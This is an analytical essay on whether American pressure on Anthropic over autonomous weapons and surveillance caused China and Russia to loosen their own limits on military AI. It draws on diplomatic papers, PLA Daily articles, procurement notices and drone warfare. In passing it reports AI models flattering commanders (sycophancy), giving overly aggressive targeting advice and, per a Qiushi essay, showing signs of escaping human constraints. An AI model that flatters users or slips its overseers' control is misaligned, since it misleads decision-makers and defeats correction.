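Governments keep some limits, and some exceptions to them, secret on purpose. The classified annex to Memorandum 11 was due in early September. It could contain stricter rules than the public text or looser ones, and a foreign government that cannot read it has to guess. Finding no sign of a change is little comfort. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival has secretly loosened a limit, and its spies would discover such a change only 20% of the time. If they find nothing, the estimate becomes

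(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.94 ≈ 26%

If a government thought there was a 30% chance that a rival had changed a limit set in published law, and it would notice such a change 95% of the time, finding no change would lower its estimate to about 2%.

Software makes limits on military AI harder to check than limits on missiles. Changing one setting may be enough to let a drone attack without waiting for an operator to confirm each target, and the drone looks the same on the runway either way. Even a stolen copy of the code might not reveal whether an operator will confirm each target if the code supports both modes and the commander chooses between them before launch.

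Even watching the weapon in action may not show whether human judgement carries weight. Fudan University argues that it does only if operators have enough information, enough time, real authority to refuse, and records that others can trace. Outsiders can rarely see any of these. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in May that US forces had used the Maven system in strikes on 13,000 targets in Iran over 38 days, or about one every four minutes. This rate doesn't show how long a person spent on each target, because that depends on how many people were checking them.

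Dong Ting, another contributor to the Tsinghua collection, writes that when trust is low, people give anything unclear "the worst-case interpretation by default". Dong is writing about disinformation, but the habit would distort judgements about weapons too. The Fudan researchers avoided it when discussing the explosion at a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February, which killed at least 165 people. They cited reports that an American missile had probably hit the school, but declined to blame an AI system because the public evidence was insufficient.

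Propaganda overstates both the limits governments place on military AI and the strength of their weapons, because governments want to look responsible and strong. Analysts can compare what a government tells foreigners with what it teaches its own officers. A training manual is usually better evidence than a position paper, because an army that misleads its officers about when they may fire will suffer for it in combat.

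Translation introduces errors that are harder to notice. The Chinese word *zizhu* means "autonomous" in the phrase for autonomous weapons, but in the common official phrase *zizhu kekong* it means that China makes a technology itself and doesn't depend on foreigners for it. A careless translator could turn a requirement for domestic computer chips into one for autonomous machines. The word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a Chinese call for AI *anquan* may be about accidents, hackers or both. Translating the Pentagon's "human judgment" into Chinese as "human control" would make the American rule sound stricter than it is.

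Another common error is what intelligence analysts call mirror-imaging, or assuming that a rival government works like one's own. An American who finds no Chinese version of Directive 3000.09 may conclude that the PLA has no limit, but the PLA rarely publishes its rules and could impose one by internal order. A Chinese official used to central direction might see a single plan behind the Pentagon's attack on Anthropic and the Commerce Department's export order. The Fudan researchers mostly avoided this error. They described American agencies as having different interests, with some agencies still wanting Anthropic's models, and the company as having its own preferences.

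### Why company limits are easier to see

Company limits are much less secret than military rules. Anthropic publishes its usage policy, Amodei explained the two refusals in public, and anyone with an account can test what the commercial version of Claude declines to do. When a government presses a company to drop such a limit, the dispute produces leaks, lawsuits and angry posts from politicians. A defence ministry can often rewrite a targeting rule without any of these.

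Foreigners therefore hear about a biased sample of the changes. If ten company limits and ten state limits loosened in a year, and outsiders learned of nine company changes and two state changes, company limits would make up 82% of the changes they knew about but only half of all changes. A rival could easily mistake the visible changes for the important ones.

A visible limit may also never have restrained much. Under Google's classified agreement, according to a press report that Fudan University cites, its models should not serve domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human supervision. But the agreement also allows "any lawful government purpose" and gives Google no veto over the government's lawful operational decisions. Fudan's researchers doubt that anyone can verify whether such principles are followed once a model is on a classified network. They also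 observe that when the government buys from eight companies at once, each company is less able to enforce its own policy. The move to multiple suppliers may matter more than the ban on Anthropic, though it attracted far less attention.

American officials can't see as much of what happens in China. Chinese AI companies don't challenge the PLA in open court, and their silence could mean that they set no limits, that they settle disagreements privately, or that nobody dares to object. American officials may therefore underestimate any restraint in China. Chinese officials get a detailed picture of restraint collapsing in the United States, though it may be exaggerated.

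A Chinese officer planning against American drones would find the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, more useful than the Anthropic case. Memorandum 11 requires the Pentagon to review the directive every year, so comparing successive public versions could show whether the US government is changing its own limits on these weapons.

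## Has China loosened its limits since the pressure began?

Outsiders have no Chinese counterpart to Directive 3000.09 to compare from year to year, so they rely mostly on the papers and speeches that Chinese diplomats prepare for UN meetings. China called for human control of weapons in these before the US government's clash with Anthropic and has continued to since. But it defined its limits so loosely that the PLA could leave much more to machines without contradicting them, and very little is public about the orders Chinese officers follow.

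### What China had promised by the end of 2025

The *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives the country's general position. It says that "relevant weapon systems" must be under human control, that states should try to ensure that people can suspend them at any time, and that humans bear the final responsibility. It also warns against the premature use of technologies that could have serious consequences. China presented these as things that "countries need to" do. It was recommending rules to every country, presumably including itself, and did not say which it had already imposed on the PLA.

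In August 2022 China told other governments which weapons it would ban outright. It was addressing the expert group on autonomous weapons that meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that decides by consensus. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) lists five traits of an "unacceptable" weapon:

| Trait | Meaning in the paper |
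|---|---|
| Lethality | It carries enough explosive, or other means, to kill |
| Autonomy | No human intervenes or has control at any point in the task |
| No termination | Nobody can stop it once it has started |
| Indiscriminate killing | It kills and maims whatever the conditions, setting or target |
| Evolution | It learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond what people expected |

China proposed banning only weapons that have all five traits on its list, so a weapon that lacks any one of them falls outside the ban. Few armies would want a weapon with all five anyway, because one that nobody can switch off and that attacks regardless of target also endangers the side that launches it. The list is open-ended, and adding a sixth required trait would narrow the ban further.

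Under China's definitions, "acceptable" weapons may have a high degree of autonomy as long as they remain under human control, can be suspended at any time, and comply with the laws of war. Each country would decide how to regulate them. Suppose an officer sends a swarm of drones to destroy armoured vehicles in a given area, and the drones find and attack the vehicles without further human approval. Anthropic's limit would rule this out as a fully autonomous weapon, but China's definitions could allow it if the officer can call the drones back.

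Some weapons also fit neither category. The ban doesn't cover a missile that picks its own target reasonably well but can't be recalled after launch, because the missile lacks some of the five traits. It isn't acceptable either, because nobody can suspend it. The requirement that people be able to suspend a weapon at any time is probably the most demanding part of China's position. If the PLA applied it strictly, the requirement would exclude some weapons that the American directive allows after review.

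In *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (Lieber Institute, 2026), Gerald Mako argues that the five-part test excludes many of the systems China is developing. Mako finds that China's position is closer to a human supervising "on the loop" than to a human approving each target. China had not changed the test by the end of the expert group's 2025 sessions, so this permissive reading was available long before Hegseth's ultimatum.

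Chinese diplomats repeated the general principles during 2025. In April, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, they asked all countries to keep weapons under human control, with humans ultimately responsible. In October they said China would support negotiating a binding treaty "when the conditions are mature", meaning after states had agreed on what an autonomous weapon is and which ones to regulate. The next month, 156 states backed a UN resolution urging faster work towards such a treaty. The United States and Russia voted against it, and China abstained.

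China's last major statement before the pressure began was an arms control white paper of November 2025, available on its Ministry of Foreign Affairs website. In it, China insists on "human primacy" and human control of "all relevant weapons systems", and promises that it "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race". But in the same sentence as that promise, China says it will modernise its forces in line with "global military revolution trends" and its own security needs. If the United States fields weapons that choose their own targets, a Chinese planner could call that a global trend and follow it without breaking the promise.

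China had made a more specific commitment on nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed the principle that humans should keep control over decisions to use them (The News International, *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI*, 2026). The commitment covers only that decision and does not apply to drones.

Few of these texts bind Chinese forces. A position paper has no legal effect, and a binding internal order would probably be secret. The firmest obligation comes from Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which China has joined. It requires states to review whether new weapons would be lawful. Mako notes that China, like other major powers, reveals very little about its reviews. Outsiders therefore know much more about what China recommends to the world than about the rules it sets for its own commanders.

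### The official replies in March

On 3 March 2026, four days after Trump's ban on Anthropic, a Shenzhen TV reporter asked China's foreign ministry about a report that the Pentagon was negotiating with leading AI companies over tools to search China's power grids and other networks for weaknesses to exploit in a conflict. A source familiar with the Pentagon's thinking had called the effort a response to a "lack of guardrails" in China.

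Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, called the United States the leading source of instability in cyberspace and complained that Washington asks major technology companies to serve its political and military aims directly. She said China would protect itself "with all measures necessary" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks*, 2026). The exchange resembles a small security dilemma, in which each side presents its conduct as a response to the other's. But Mao mentioned neither Anthropic nor human control, so her reply is poor evidence of how Beijing saw the dispute.

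On 11 March, a reporter asked China's defence ministry about the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of American companies' AI, and about the heavy use of AI in the operations against Venezuela and Iran. Jiang Bin, the ministry's spokesperson, answered that unrestricted military use of AI, and "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death", would erode ethical restraint and accountability in war and could cause a loss of control over the technology. Jiang added that the world of *The Terminator*, the American film about machines at war with humans, might come true. Dawn's *China sounds alarm over US military use of AI* (2026) led with that remark, while *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, left it out and began with his call for human control.

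In the bilingual text from China's Ministry of National Defense, the English version states a more specific limit than the Chinese. In Chinese, Jiang said that humans must take the leading role in military uses of AI. The English adds that "all relevant weapon systems must be put under human control". These words nearly repeat the November white paper, so the translator may just have added a familiar phrase.

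Jiang treated the lawful-use demand as a sign of how the United States conducts war, which fits the second link in the claim about rivals, that they read the pressure as a loss of restraint. Nothing in the reply supports the third or fourth link. Jiang did not say that China would have to match the United States, or that its own limits depended on American ones. A government that wanted to prepare the public for looser rules could have complained that American conduct left it no choice. Beijing instead used the occasion to look more responsible than Washington, which would have been harder if it had announced looser limits of its own.

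### How Chinese commentators explained the dispute

Many Chinese commentators enjoyed seeing Anthropic in trouble. The company had restricted Chinese-controlled firms and campaigned for tighter limits on China's access to computing power. On 23 February, the day Hegseth summoned its leaders, it also accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of large-scale distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, found that Chinese outlets dismissed this as "the thief crying thief", because Anthropic had trained its own models on data taken from the internet without permission. The technology site 36Kr thought that Anthropic had timed the accusation to help itself in the contract dispute.

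Chinese commentators also accused Washington of hypocrisy for punishing a company that refused to help with mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, after long warning that China would use AI for both. American officials say that nobody can trust Chinese technology because Beijing can compel its companies to cooperate. The Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US*, a survey of Chinese social media and official and semi-official outlets, found commentators asking why anyone should trust American AI if Washington can do the same.

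Some outlets focused on disorder. One described "chaos at the heart of US tech governance", and TMTPost, a business and technology site, predicted the end of the alliance between Washington and Silicon Valley. The Atlantic Council observes that Beijing gains if people see American AI as badly governed and its military use as risky. The commentary is therefore better evidence of what the Chinese authorities were happy to let people read than of what military planners concluded.

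Writers whose commentary the Atlantic Council surveyed argue that companies were never going to set limits on armed forces. In their view, companies may choose whether to work for the military but cannot tell it how to use what it buys, and company restrictions will not last once AI becomes essential to war. Some cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause training when its models reached certain danger thresholds. According to ChinaTalk, many Chinese observers think their country settled the matter years ago and never pretended that AI companies could restrict military use.

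Anyone who believes this has little reason to judge American restraint by how Anthropic was treated. The belief also suggests that Chinese companies set few limits for their government to break. ChinaTalk makes the same point about Anthropic's other refusal, noting that companies in China must hand over user data if the government asks and that domestic surveillance is taken for granted there.

Some Taiwanese commentators think China has no effective limits. Hsieh Pei-Shiue, of Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research, wrote that ethical principles influence politicians and companies only in democracies, and that leaders elsewhere are "entirely unconstrained" by them. A user of PTT, a Taiwanese online forum, asked whether DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, would dare tell the PLA what it could not do with his company's models. The forum user has a good point about companies,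 but Hsieh's broader claim overlooks the non-ethical reasons an authoritarian army might have for keeping its officers in charge. If Hsieh is right, though, China has no limits for American pressure to loosen.

Other Chinese experts took Anthropic's limits seriously. Xinzhi Observatory, a column on the news site Guancha, argued that the company was consistent in setting limits for both Beijing and the Pentagon, because it regarded powerful AI as dangerous in anyone's hands. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University said in *China Daily*, a state newspaper, that current language models are too unpredictable for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance (Yang, 2026, *AI risks come to fore amid standoff with Anthropic*). Amodei made much the same technical objection to autonomous weapons. Jiang also warned that the Pentagon's push could feed a global arms race.

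Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told the same newspaper that punishing companies for their guardrails encourages the industry to "prioritize contracts over constraints". Sun wanted governments to agree on a minimum standard of "meaningful human control" for the most dangerous lethal uses. Neither Jiang nor Sun suggested that China should relax its own limits in response. Their warnings about a race are closer to the arms-race models than the jokes about Anthropic are. But the warnings are predictions about the world in general, and they appeared in a newspaper written mainly for foreigners.

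Chinese thinking about autonomy was also changing before the dispute. In February 2025, a year before Hegseth's ultimatum, the scholar Zhu Qichao wrote in the Communist Party's *People's Daily* that the human role in combat was shifting from "in the loop" to "on the loop". Zhu worried about how to assign responsibility and how to keep autonomous weapons within human ethics, and ChinaTalk takes the article as a sign that Beijing regarded such weapons as a question for further study. But if Chinese drone crews moved to this supervisory role in 2026, they would be following a shift Zhu had described before the United States put any pressure on Anthropic.

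### What the PLA's newspaper tells its officers

*PLA Daily*, the newspaper that officers read, gives a better idea of the PLA's thinking than replies to reporters do. It is the official paper of the Central Military Commission, and nothing appears in it without authorisation. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 of its articles published between January 2018 and June 2026, and took the detailed counts from about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or the party's control of the army.

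Lim counted the *PLA Daily* articles that explicitly gave the final decision, or responsibility for it, to a human commander rather than a machine. The count rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Articles that mentioned AI or unmanned systems rose from 967 to 2,513, so the share with such a statement rose from 4.7% to 6.1%. Most of the 3.4-fold increase in the count reflects the newspaper's growing interest in the subject, since articles that linked AI to command roughly tripled. Still, *PLA Daily* did not drop the principle of human authority as it became more enthusiastic about AI.

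The argument for the principle is mainly professional. In *PLA Daily* articles, AI is an assistant that sorts information and drafts options, but only a commander can bear the risks and responsibilities of war. Lim found this kind of language more than 20 times as often as arguments about the party's control, though the two are hard to separate in the PLA.

Lim's software looked for keywords and nearby phrases such as "the commander decides" and "human-in-the-loop", and nobody read and classified each article. An article that mentioned the human in the loop mainly to describe how that role was changing might therefore have counted as support for it. Lim treats the numbers as a measure of how often the newspaper uses certain ideas. They show a position that the PLA has repeatedly authorised and not revised, but Lim does not claim they show that the PLA is sincere.

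The annual counts end in 2025, before the pressure on Anthropic began, so they cannot show a response to it. Lim's collection runs to June 2026, but the published article gives no figure for commander authority in the first six months of 2026. Comparing January and February with March to June would be a simple first test, although a few months of articles might vary a good deal by chance.

Lim counts 77 articles in the newspaper linking AI to data quality in 2025, and 71 in the first half of 2026. The faster pace suggests growing concern about whether the PLA's AI will work, which is a reason to keep people involved. However, some of those articles came out before the dispute, and an army can respond to bad data by improving it.

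In June 2026, a *PLA Daily* article raised the related danger of AI "sycophancy", the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear even when it is wrong. It called this a "severe threat" to military decisions, according to Liu's *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*. If a commander already favours an attack, such a model may leave out the evidence against it. The usual remedy of having a person make the final decision works badly here, because the model is telling that person what they want to hear. The *PLA Daily* article also said that generative AI was rapidly entering command, intelligence assessment and wargaming, so the PLA was expanding its use of AI while worrying about it.

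Even the strongest of these statements about commanders does not guarantee that a person will approve each strike. A commander can take full responsibility for an attack and still let drones choose the targets, as under the American directive. *PLA Daily* discusses commanders who delegate limited autonomy and keep the power to intervene. The PLA could therefore let drones choose targets in more situations without strictly contradicting the newspaper's statements that the commander decides.

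### China's position after the summer

Chinese officials kept asking for controls on AI later in the year. In September, China's defence minister proposed more international oversight of how countries develop and use the technology, Infox.ru reported. In November, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. If party leaders share that fear, they have a reason for caution that does not depend on American rules. But the essay was about AI governance in general, and leaders who fear superintelligence might still want drones that can identify tanks.

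The UN talks allow a more direct comparison with China's earlier position. The expert group adopted its report on autonomous weapons by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript, so China did not block it. In November the members of the CCW met in Geneva to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty. They agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument, which may or may not be binding. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that the two countries weakened the text over several days, and that Russia refused even the word "negotiate". CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributes the weak result to opposition from the United States and Russia.

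Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), relaying a report in the *Guardian*, lists China among the states that expressed support or willingness for a new protocol. That looks slightly more favourable to a treaty than China's abstention a year earlier, but the difference may mean little. The same report puts "European and NATO states" in the supportive group and then names Britain, France and Germany among the countries that resisted a binding law, so "willingness" covers a wide range of positions. China had also said in 2025 that it would support a treaty once conditions were right, and while Russia was blocking the talks, China did not have to say whether those conditions had been met.

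China's public diplomacy had therefore not become more permissive by late November. Mako had reported in March that China had submitted no new working papers to the expert group and had not changed its rhetoric there, and expected Beijing to keep repeating familiar themes. China's later statements mostly matched that expectation, and none announced a looser or stricter rule for Chinese forces.

China's diplomatic statements are much weaker evidence of what the PLA does than of China's official position. An army can change its orders, field a new weapon or sell one abroad without any change in what its country's diplomats say. China's stated limits would still allow a great many weapons, so they would be among the last places to show any loosening.

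### What loosening would look like

| Where a change could appear | What would count as loosening | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomatic papers | China stops asking that people can suspend a weapon at any time | Diplomats may keep the words after practice has changed |
| *PLA Daily* | Articles argue that a machine may make the final decision | Editors may be trying out an idea that commanders later reject |
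| Orders and training manuals | Officers no longer have to confirm each target | Outsiders rarely know what the earlier rule was |
| Weapons in service | A drone attacks in an exercise without an operator's approval | The PLA may have ordered it years before 2026 |
| Weapons exports | A Chinese company sells a drone with no step for confirming targets | The PLA may use a different version |

The fourth row is especially easy to misread because of the delay between ordering a weapon and fielding it. If the PLA shows off a drone in 2027 that selects its own targets, people will probably connect it with the American decisions of 2026, even though engineers may have settled the design in 2023. A software change or an order to existing units could follow American events much more quickly, but outsiders are least likely to see either.

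To be attributed to American pressure, a change would also have to differ from what China already planned to do. Suppose the PLA had planned to let drones choose their own targets in two more kinds of mission each year. If it added two in 2026, that would be a loosening, but there would be no sign that Washington had caused it. If it added six, something would have sped up the plan, but the war in Iran or a successful test could explain the difference just as well as the pressure on Anthropic. An internal document that gave American policy as the reason would be far better evidence than the timing alone.

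Beijing can also loosen a limit by reinterpreting "human control", which could mean anything from approving each shot to setting a weapon's task before launch. According to InternetUA, a Ukrainian site relaying a Reuters report, Jiang Tianjiao proposed in September that China and the United States agree on a definition of meaningful human control, because otherwise they might use the same words while permitting different degrees of autonomy. The proposal comes from a joint American and Chinese paper, Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Without an agreed definition, China could move from the strictest meaning to the loosest and truthfully say that its policy had not changed.

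### Conviction or diplomatic advantage

Some of China's public restraint may be sincere. *PLA Daily* has insisted on the commander's authority since at least 2018, long before China could exploit the US government's quarrel with Anthropic. Much of its argument is practical, and an army that worries about corrupted data and models that are biased towards agreeing with their users has reason to want people to check AI output. Xi's distrust of his own officers could instead push China towards relying on AI, but that motive would also be domestic.

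China also clearly benefits diplomatically. It can criticise the lawful-use demand, call for human control and support a treaty in principle without giving up or risking much. Signalling theorists would call most of this "cheap talk". China probably doesn't want the weapons it has offered to ban, Russia and the United States have taken most of the blame for stopping the treaty, and nobody can inspect Chinese drones to see who approves their targets.

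Beijing may also believe in the limits while benefiting from them diplomatically. Officers might want commanders to keep control because they distrust the machines, while diplomats use the same principle to embarrass Washington. Those motives would lead to different choices only if a limit put China at a military disadvantage, for instance if Chinese drones began losing to American ones because they waited for permission to fire.

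China could make its position more convincing before then by dropping the requirement that a weapon have all five traits to be banned, publishing how it reviews autonomous weapons, or telling other governments which kinds of attack need a person's approval. Each step would give up some freedom or secrecy that the PLA probably values, so dropping the five-trait requirement would be the most persuasive step and perhaps the least likely.

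## Would rivals loosen their limits whatever Washington did?

China and Russia had reasons to automate more of their warfare long before the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. If those reasons were strong enough, both governments would have relaxed their limits anyway, and the American pressure made little difference. In the arms-race models, their reaction curves would be flat, meaning that their choices would stay the same whatever the United States did.

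For China, the argument relies on what the PLA was already buying, how little power Chinese companies have to refuse the state, and the party's doubts about its own officers. For Russia, it relies mostly on the war in Ukraine.

### What the PLA was buying before 2026

*China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul of Georgetown University's CSET, analyses more than 9,000 AI-related procurement notices that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The researchers used keywords and a language model to pick out and translate the notices, then read a large subset themselves and checked the Chinese text. The latest notices came out 14 months before Hegseth's ultimatum.

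The PLA wanted AI for war on land, at sea, in the air, in space and online. In one notice, it sought a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. In others, it asked for software to predict political unrest from news and social media, recognise submarines by their sound, or make deepfakes from a library of material in at least ten languages. Most budgets were small, and many deadlines were only three to six months away, which suggests that the PLA was testing many ideas.

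This is strong evidence of demand but weaker evidence about limits. American doctrine divides targeting into six steps, and most of the PLA's targeting notices concerned the first three: finding, identifying and tracking a target. Human control matters most later, in the decision to attack. Probasco and colleagues also left most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles to future studies, and those notices are the most likely to show whether a drone needs an operator's approval.

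The researchers could not tell which projects had worked or whether the PLA had adopted them. Outsiders would also struggle to check the findings, because the notices are no longer online and the study doesn't cite them individually. Nouwens (2025) concluded in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* that nobody can accurately measure how far the PLA has integrated AI into its forces.

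Other sources support the claim that the demand is old. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* draws on 59 journal articles from 2020 to 2022 in which Chinese defence experts discussed the obstacles to military AI. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), at the research organisation RAND, describe AI as central to one of Xi's top priorities for the PLA, whose most ambitious goal is to match or exceed the American military by mid-century. An army planning that far ahead probably wanted military AI before the contract dispute in Washington.

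"Whatever Washington did" is also too strong, because China's work on military AI is partly a response to American forces. Many of the PLA notices sought ways to counter American submarines, warships and satellites. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Power* (2017) reported that China was already building tools to exploit American weaknesses. In *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), an article for *Foreign Affairs*, Probasco and colleagues write that some PLA requests closely resemble American programmes such as Replicator, the Pentagon's plan for thousands of cheap drones. They fear that such parallel experiments could lock the two countries into a rapid cycle of technological change.

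In these documents, the PLA reacts to American weapons. American submarines give it a reason to buy better sonar software whether or not the Pentagon requires human judgement in its own attacks. If the pressure on Anthropic eventually produces better American weapons, the PLA may respond to those.

### Can a Chinese company refuse?

Hegseth had to press Anthropic because the company had refused him. Many people assume that no Chinese company could refuse the PLA. If they are right, Chinese companies have no limits of their own to loosen.

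Chinese law gives the state broad but limited powers over companies. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges every organisation and citizen to support and cooperate with intelligence work, and Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for that help. A company asked for its users' data would have little hope of resisting, but these articles don't oblige anyone to build a targeting system for the army. The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 lets the state requisition civilian resources, with compensation, once it has ordered mobilisation, but this power doesn't cover routine peacetime purchases.

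The United States has compulsory powers too. In February, officials suggested using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to hand over its technology, and experts disagreed about whether the law allowed it (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic* (2026)). The United States and China differ more in what a company can do after it refuses. Anthropic sued and won part of its case, whereas a Chinese company has no independent court to turn to. Chinese officials could also hurt the company through licences, loans or inspections without invoking a defence law.

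In practice, the PLA seems to attract companies more often than it compels them. It publishes notices partly to reach firms that have never worked for it, and the *Foreign Affairs* article describes subsidies and tax incentives for companies that adapt their products for defence. Private companies have won most of the contracts for PLA tools built on DeepSeek's models, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*. One of the biggest went to a private firm in Shanxi. A company that doesn't want such work can probably choose not to bid.

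Anthropic took the harder course of selling a model to the military while forbidding some uses of it. DeepSeek's licence for the models it released in 2023 and 2024 was stricter on paper, ruling out all military use. Yet Probasco and colleagues found requests to deploy DeepSeek models among the PLA's notices from those years. In January 2025 the company released its R1 model under a standard open-source licence with no such ban.

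DeepSeek may have given the PLA separate permission, and it may have changed the licence simply to help its models spread. Either way, DeepSeek did set a limit, so the claim that Chinese companies never do is wrong. But the limit had no visible effect on the army, and the company's best-known model already lacked it a year before Washington pressed Anthropic. People who make the claim are therefore mostly right to conclude that company limits do little to restrain the PLA and that American pressure could hardly weaken them further.

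### An army that doubts its own officers

The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979. Probasco and colleagues argue that its leaders want AI partly because they don't trust their officers to make good decisions quickly. The *Foreign Affairs* article warns that the PLA "may be tempted" to use decision-support systems, which analyse a situation and suggest options, in place of weak and inexperienced officers.

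This could weaken human control without anyone changing a rule. Suppose software ranks targets and an inexperienced officer must approve every strike. If the officer can't tell a good recommendation from a bad one, the approval adds little control, though China could still truthfully say that a person had made the decision.

Probasco and colleagues attribute the demand to this distrust, but the notices themselves mainly describe what the PLA wants to buy. Their explanation became more plausible in January 2026, when Xi removed Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the head of its Joint Staff Department. *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (2026) reports that official accounts blamed corruption, disloyalty to the chairman's authority and damage to the PLA's ability to fight, while outside analysts disagree about whether the main cause was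 military capability or internal politics. Whatever the cause, the PLA lost experienced commanders a month before the American dispute peaked. If it now buys more software to support their replacements, the purchases will look like a response to Washington even if the removals prompted them.

Distrust can also be a reason for caution. A party that worries about disobedient generals may worry even more about software, which it can't punish. Mark Metcalf, a retired American naval officer, said in an interview quoted by The Decoder that if an algorithm controls a weapon, "worst case, then the party loses control". Beijing could also use AI to bypass junior officers and let senior ones direct drones from headquarters, which would move human control up the chain of command without removing it.

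Some Chinese experts also have technical doubts. The Jamestown Foundation reports that defence researchers found one version of DeepSeek's model sometimes recommended overly aggressive target assignments. Institutions that support using DeepSeek in the PLA want thorough testing and oversight that preserves human authority. These are domestic reasons to keep a limit, just as inexperienced officers are a domestic reason to rely more on machines. If the domestic explanation is right, whether China's limits loosen depends on which of these worries prevails in Beijing and has little to do with the fate of an American company.

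### Russia and the jammed drone

Russia has accepted few limits on military AI, so it has few to loosen in response to American pressure on AI companies. In the UN talks in Geneva, its diplomats have said that humans should keep control of weapons, but that each state should decide how and that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. Russia, like China, is a party to Additional Protocol I and must review whether new weapons are lawful, but it publishes almost nothing about its reviews.

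Russia has also not made the one specific commitment that the other recognised nuclear powers share. The Philadelphia Inquirer's February report lists France, Britain, China and the United States as having said a human will be involved in every decision to use nuclear weapons. This doesn't prove that Russia would let a machine decide, but it means Russia has no such pledge to abandon.

Russia's interest in AI also predates the dispute. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* (2025) cites Vladimir Putin's 2017 prediction that leadership in AI would be key to global dominance. The invasion of Ukraine then gave Russia's army a more immediate reason to use AI.

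An operator usually steers a small attack drone by watching video over a radio link. Jamming can break the link, often in the last seconds before impact, when the drone is low and close to the defenders' equipment. Engineers can avoid this by connecting the drone to its operator with a thin fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam. They can also add software that keeps the drone locked on to a target the operator has already chosen, or let the drone find a target by itself.

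Russia has tried all three. By 2024 it was widely using fibre-optic drones, which leave the operator in full control. In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence said a Russian drone called the V2U could search for and select targets on its own, using a computer module from the American company Nvidia. Ukraine has an interest in making Russian weapons sound alarming, but it was also adding targeting software to its own drones for the same reason.

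Russia's use of cables as well as autonomy suggests it was solving a practical problem. Russian forces keep a person in control where a cable works, because that helps them hit the target, but they have reason to use autonomy where the cable would be too short or too heavy. The war explains this pattern better than anything Washington did to Anthropic, since Russia had adopted all of these methods by mid-2025.

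The war in Ukraine has also made Russia's behavior a poor guide to China's. Russian commanders learn within weeks whether requiring human approval makes them lose drones, while the PLA has to guess from exercises and other countries' wars. Ukraine's example might influence Beijing more than America's. If it did, China would loosen its limits because of a war unrelated to pressure on American companies.

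### What American officials say about China

Rivals may also influence American policy. American officials often point out that China has few limits, and some use this as a reason to remove limits at home. If this argument drives American policy, the pressure on Anthropic is itself a response to a rival.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the talks with Anthropic, made the best-known remark of this kind at a defence forum in California in December 2025. "The adversary has no rules on this. None," he said, according to GovCIO Media's *U.S. Faces New Era of AI-Driven Conflict with China*. Michael was talking about cyber operations and the use of AI agents to infiltrate a model, though his remark could easily be taken as a comment on autonomous weapons. Similarly, the unnamed source who spoke in March of a "lack of guardrails" in China was defending an American plan to look for weaknesses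 in Chinese power grids, not discussing Anthropic's refusal to support autonomous weapons.

Michael brought China into the argument about weapons. In February he described a scenario in which a hypersonic missile is launched from China and American forces have 90 seconds to shoot it down (DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to 'cross the Rubicon' on military AI*). In March he said on a podcast that the military needed a reliable partner as it gave armed drones and underwater vehicles more autonomy. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* presents the added autonomy as part of an effort to compete with rivals such as China, which could do the same.

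The missile example is a good argument for letting machines act quickly in defence, but it doesn't explain the break with Anthropic well, because Michael himself says the company offered an exception for that case and another for a drone swarm. He objected that exceptions don't work when nobody can predict every use of AI over the next 20 years. That is a reasonable concern for a buyer, but it would apply whatever limits China set.

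Michael's main public argument was the Pentagon's usual one about authority. He told DefenseScoop that letting a company add its own rules was "not democratic". Hegseth drew a comparison with Raytheon, which doesn't tell the military where to fire the missiles it makes. In September, Michael again demanded software "for all lawful purposes, in an unconstrained way". In his remarks in Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026), he justifies this by the needs of American forces and doesn't mention China.

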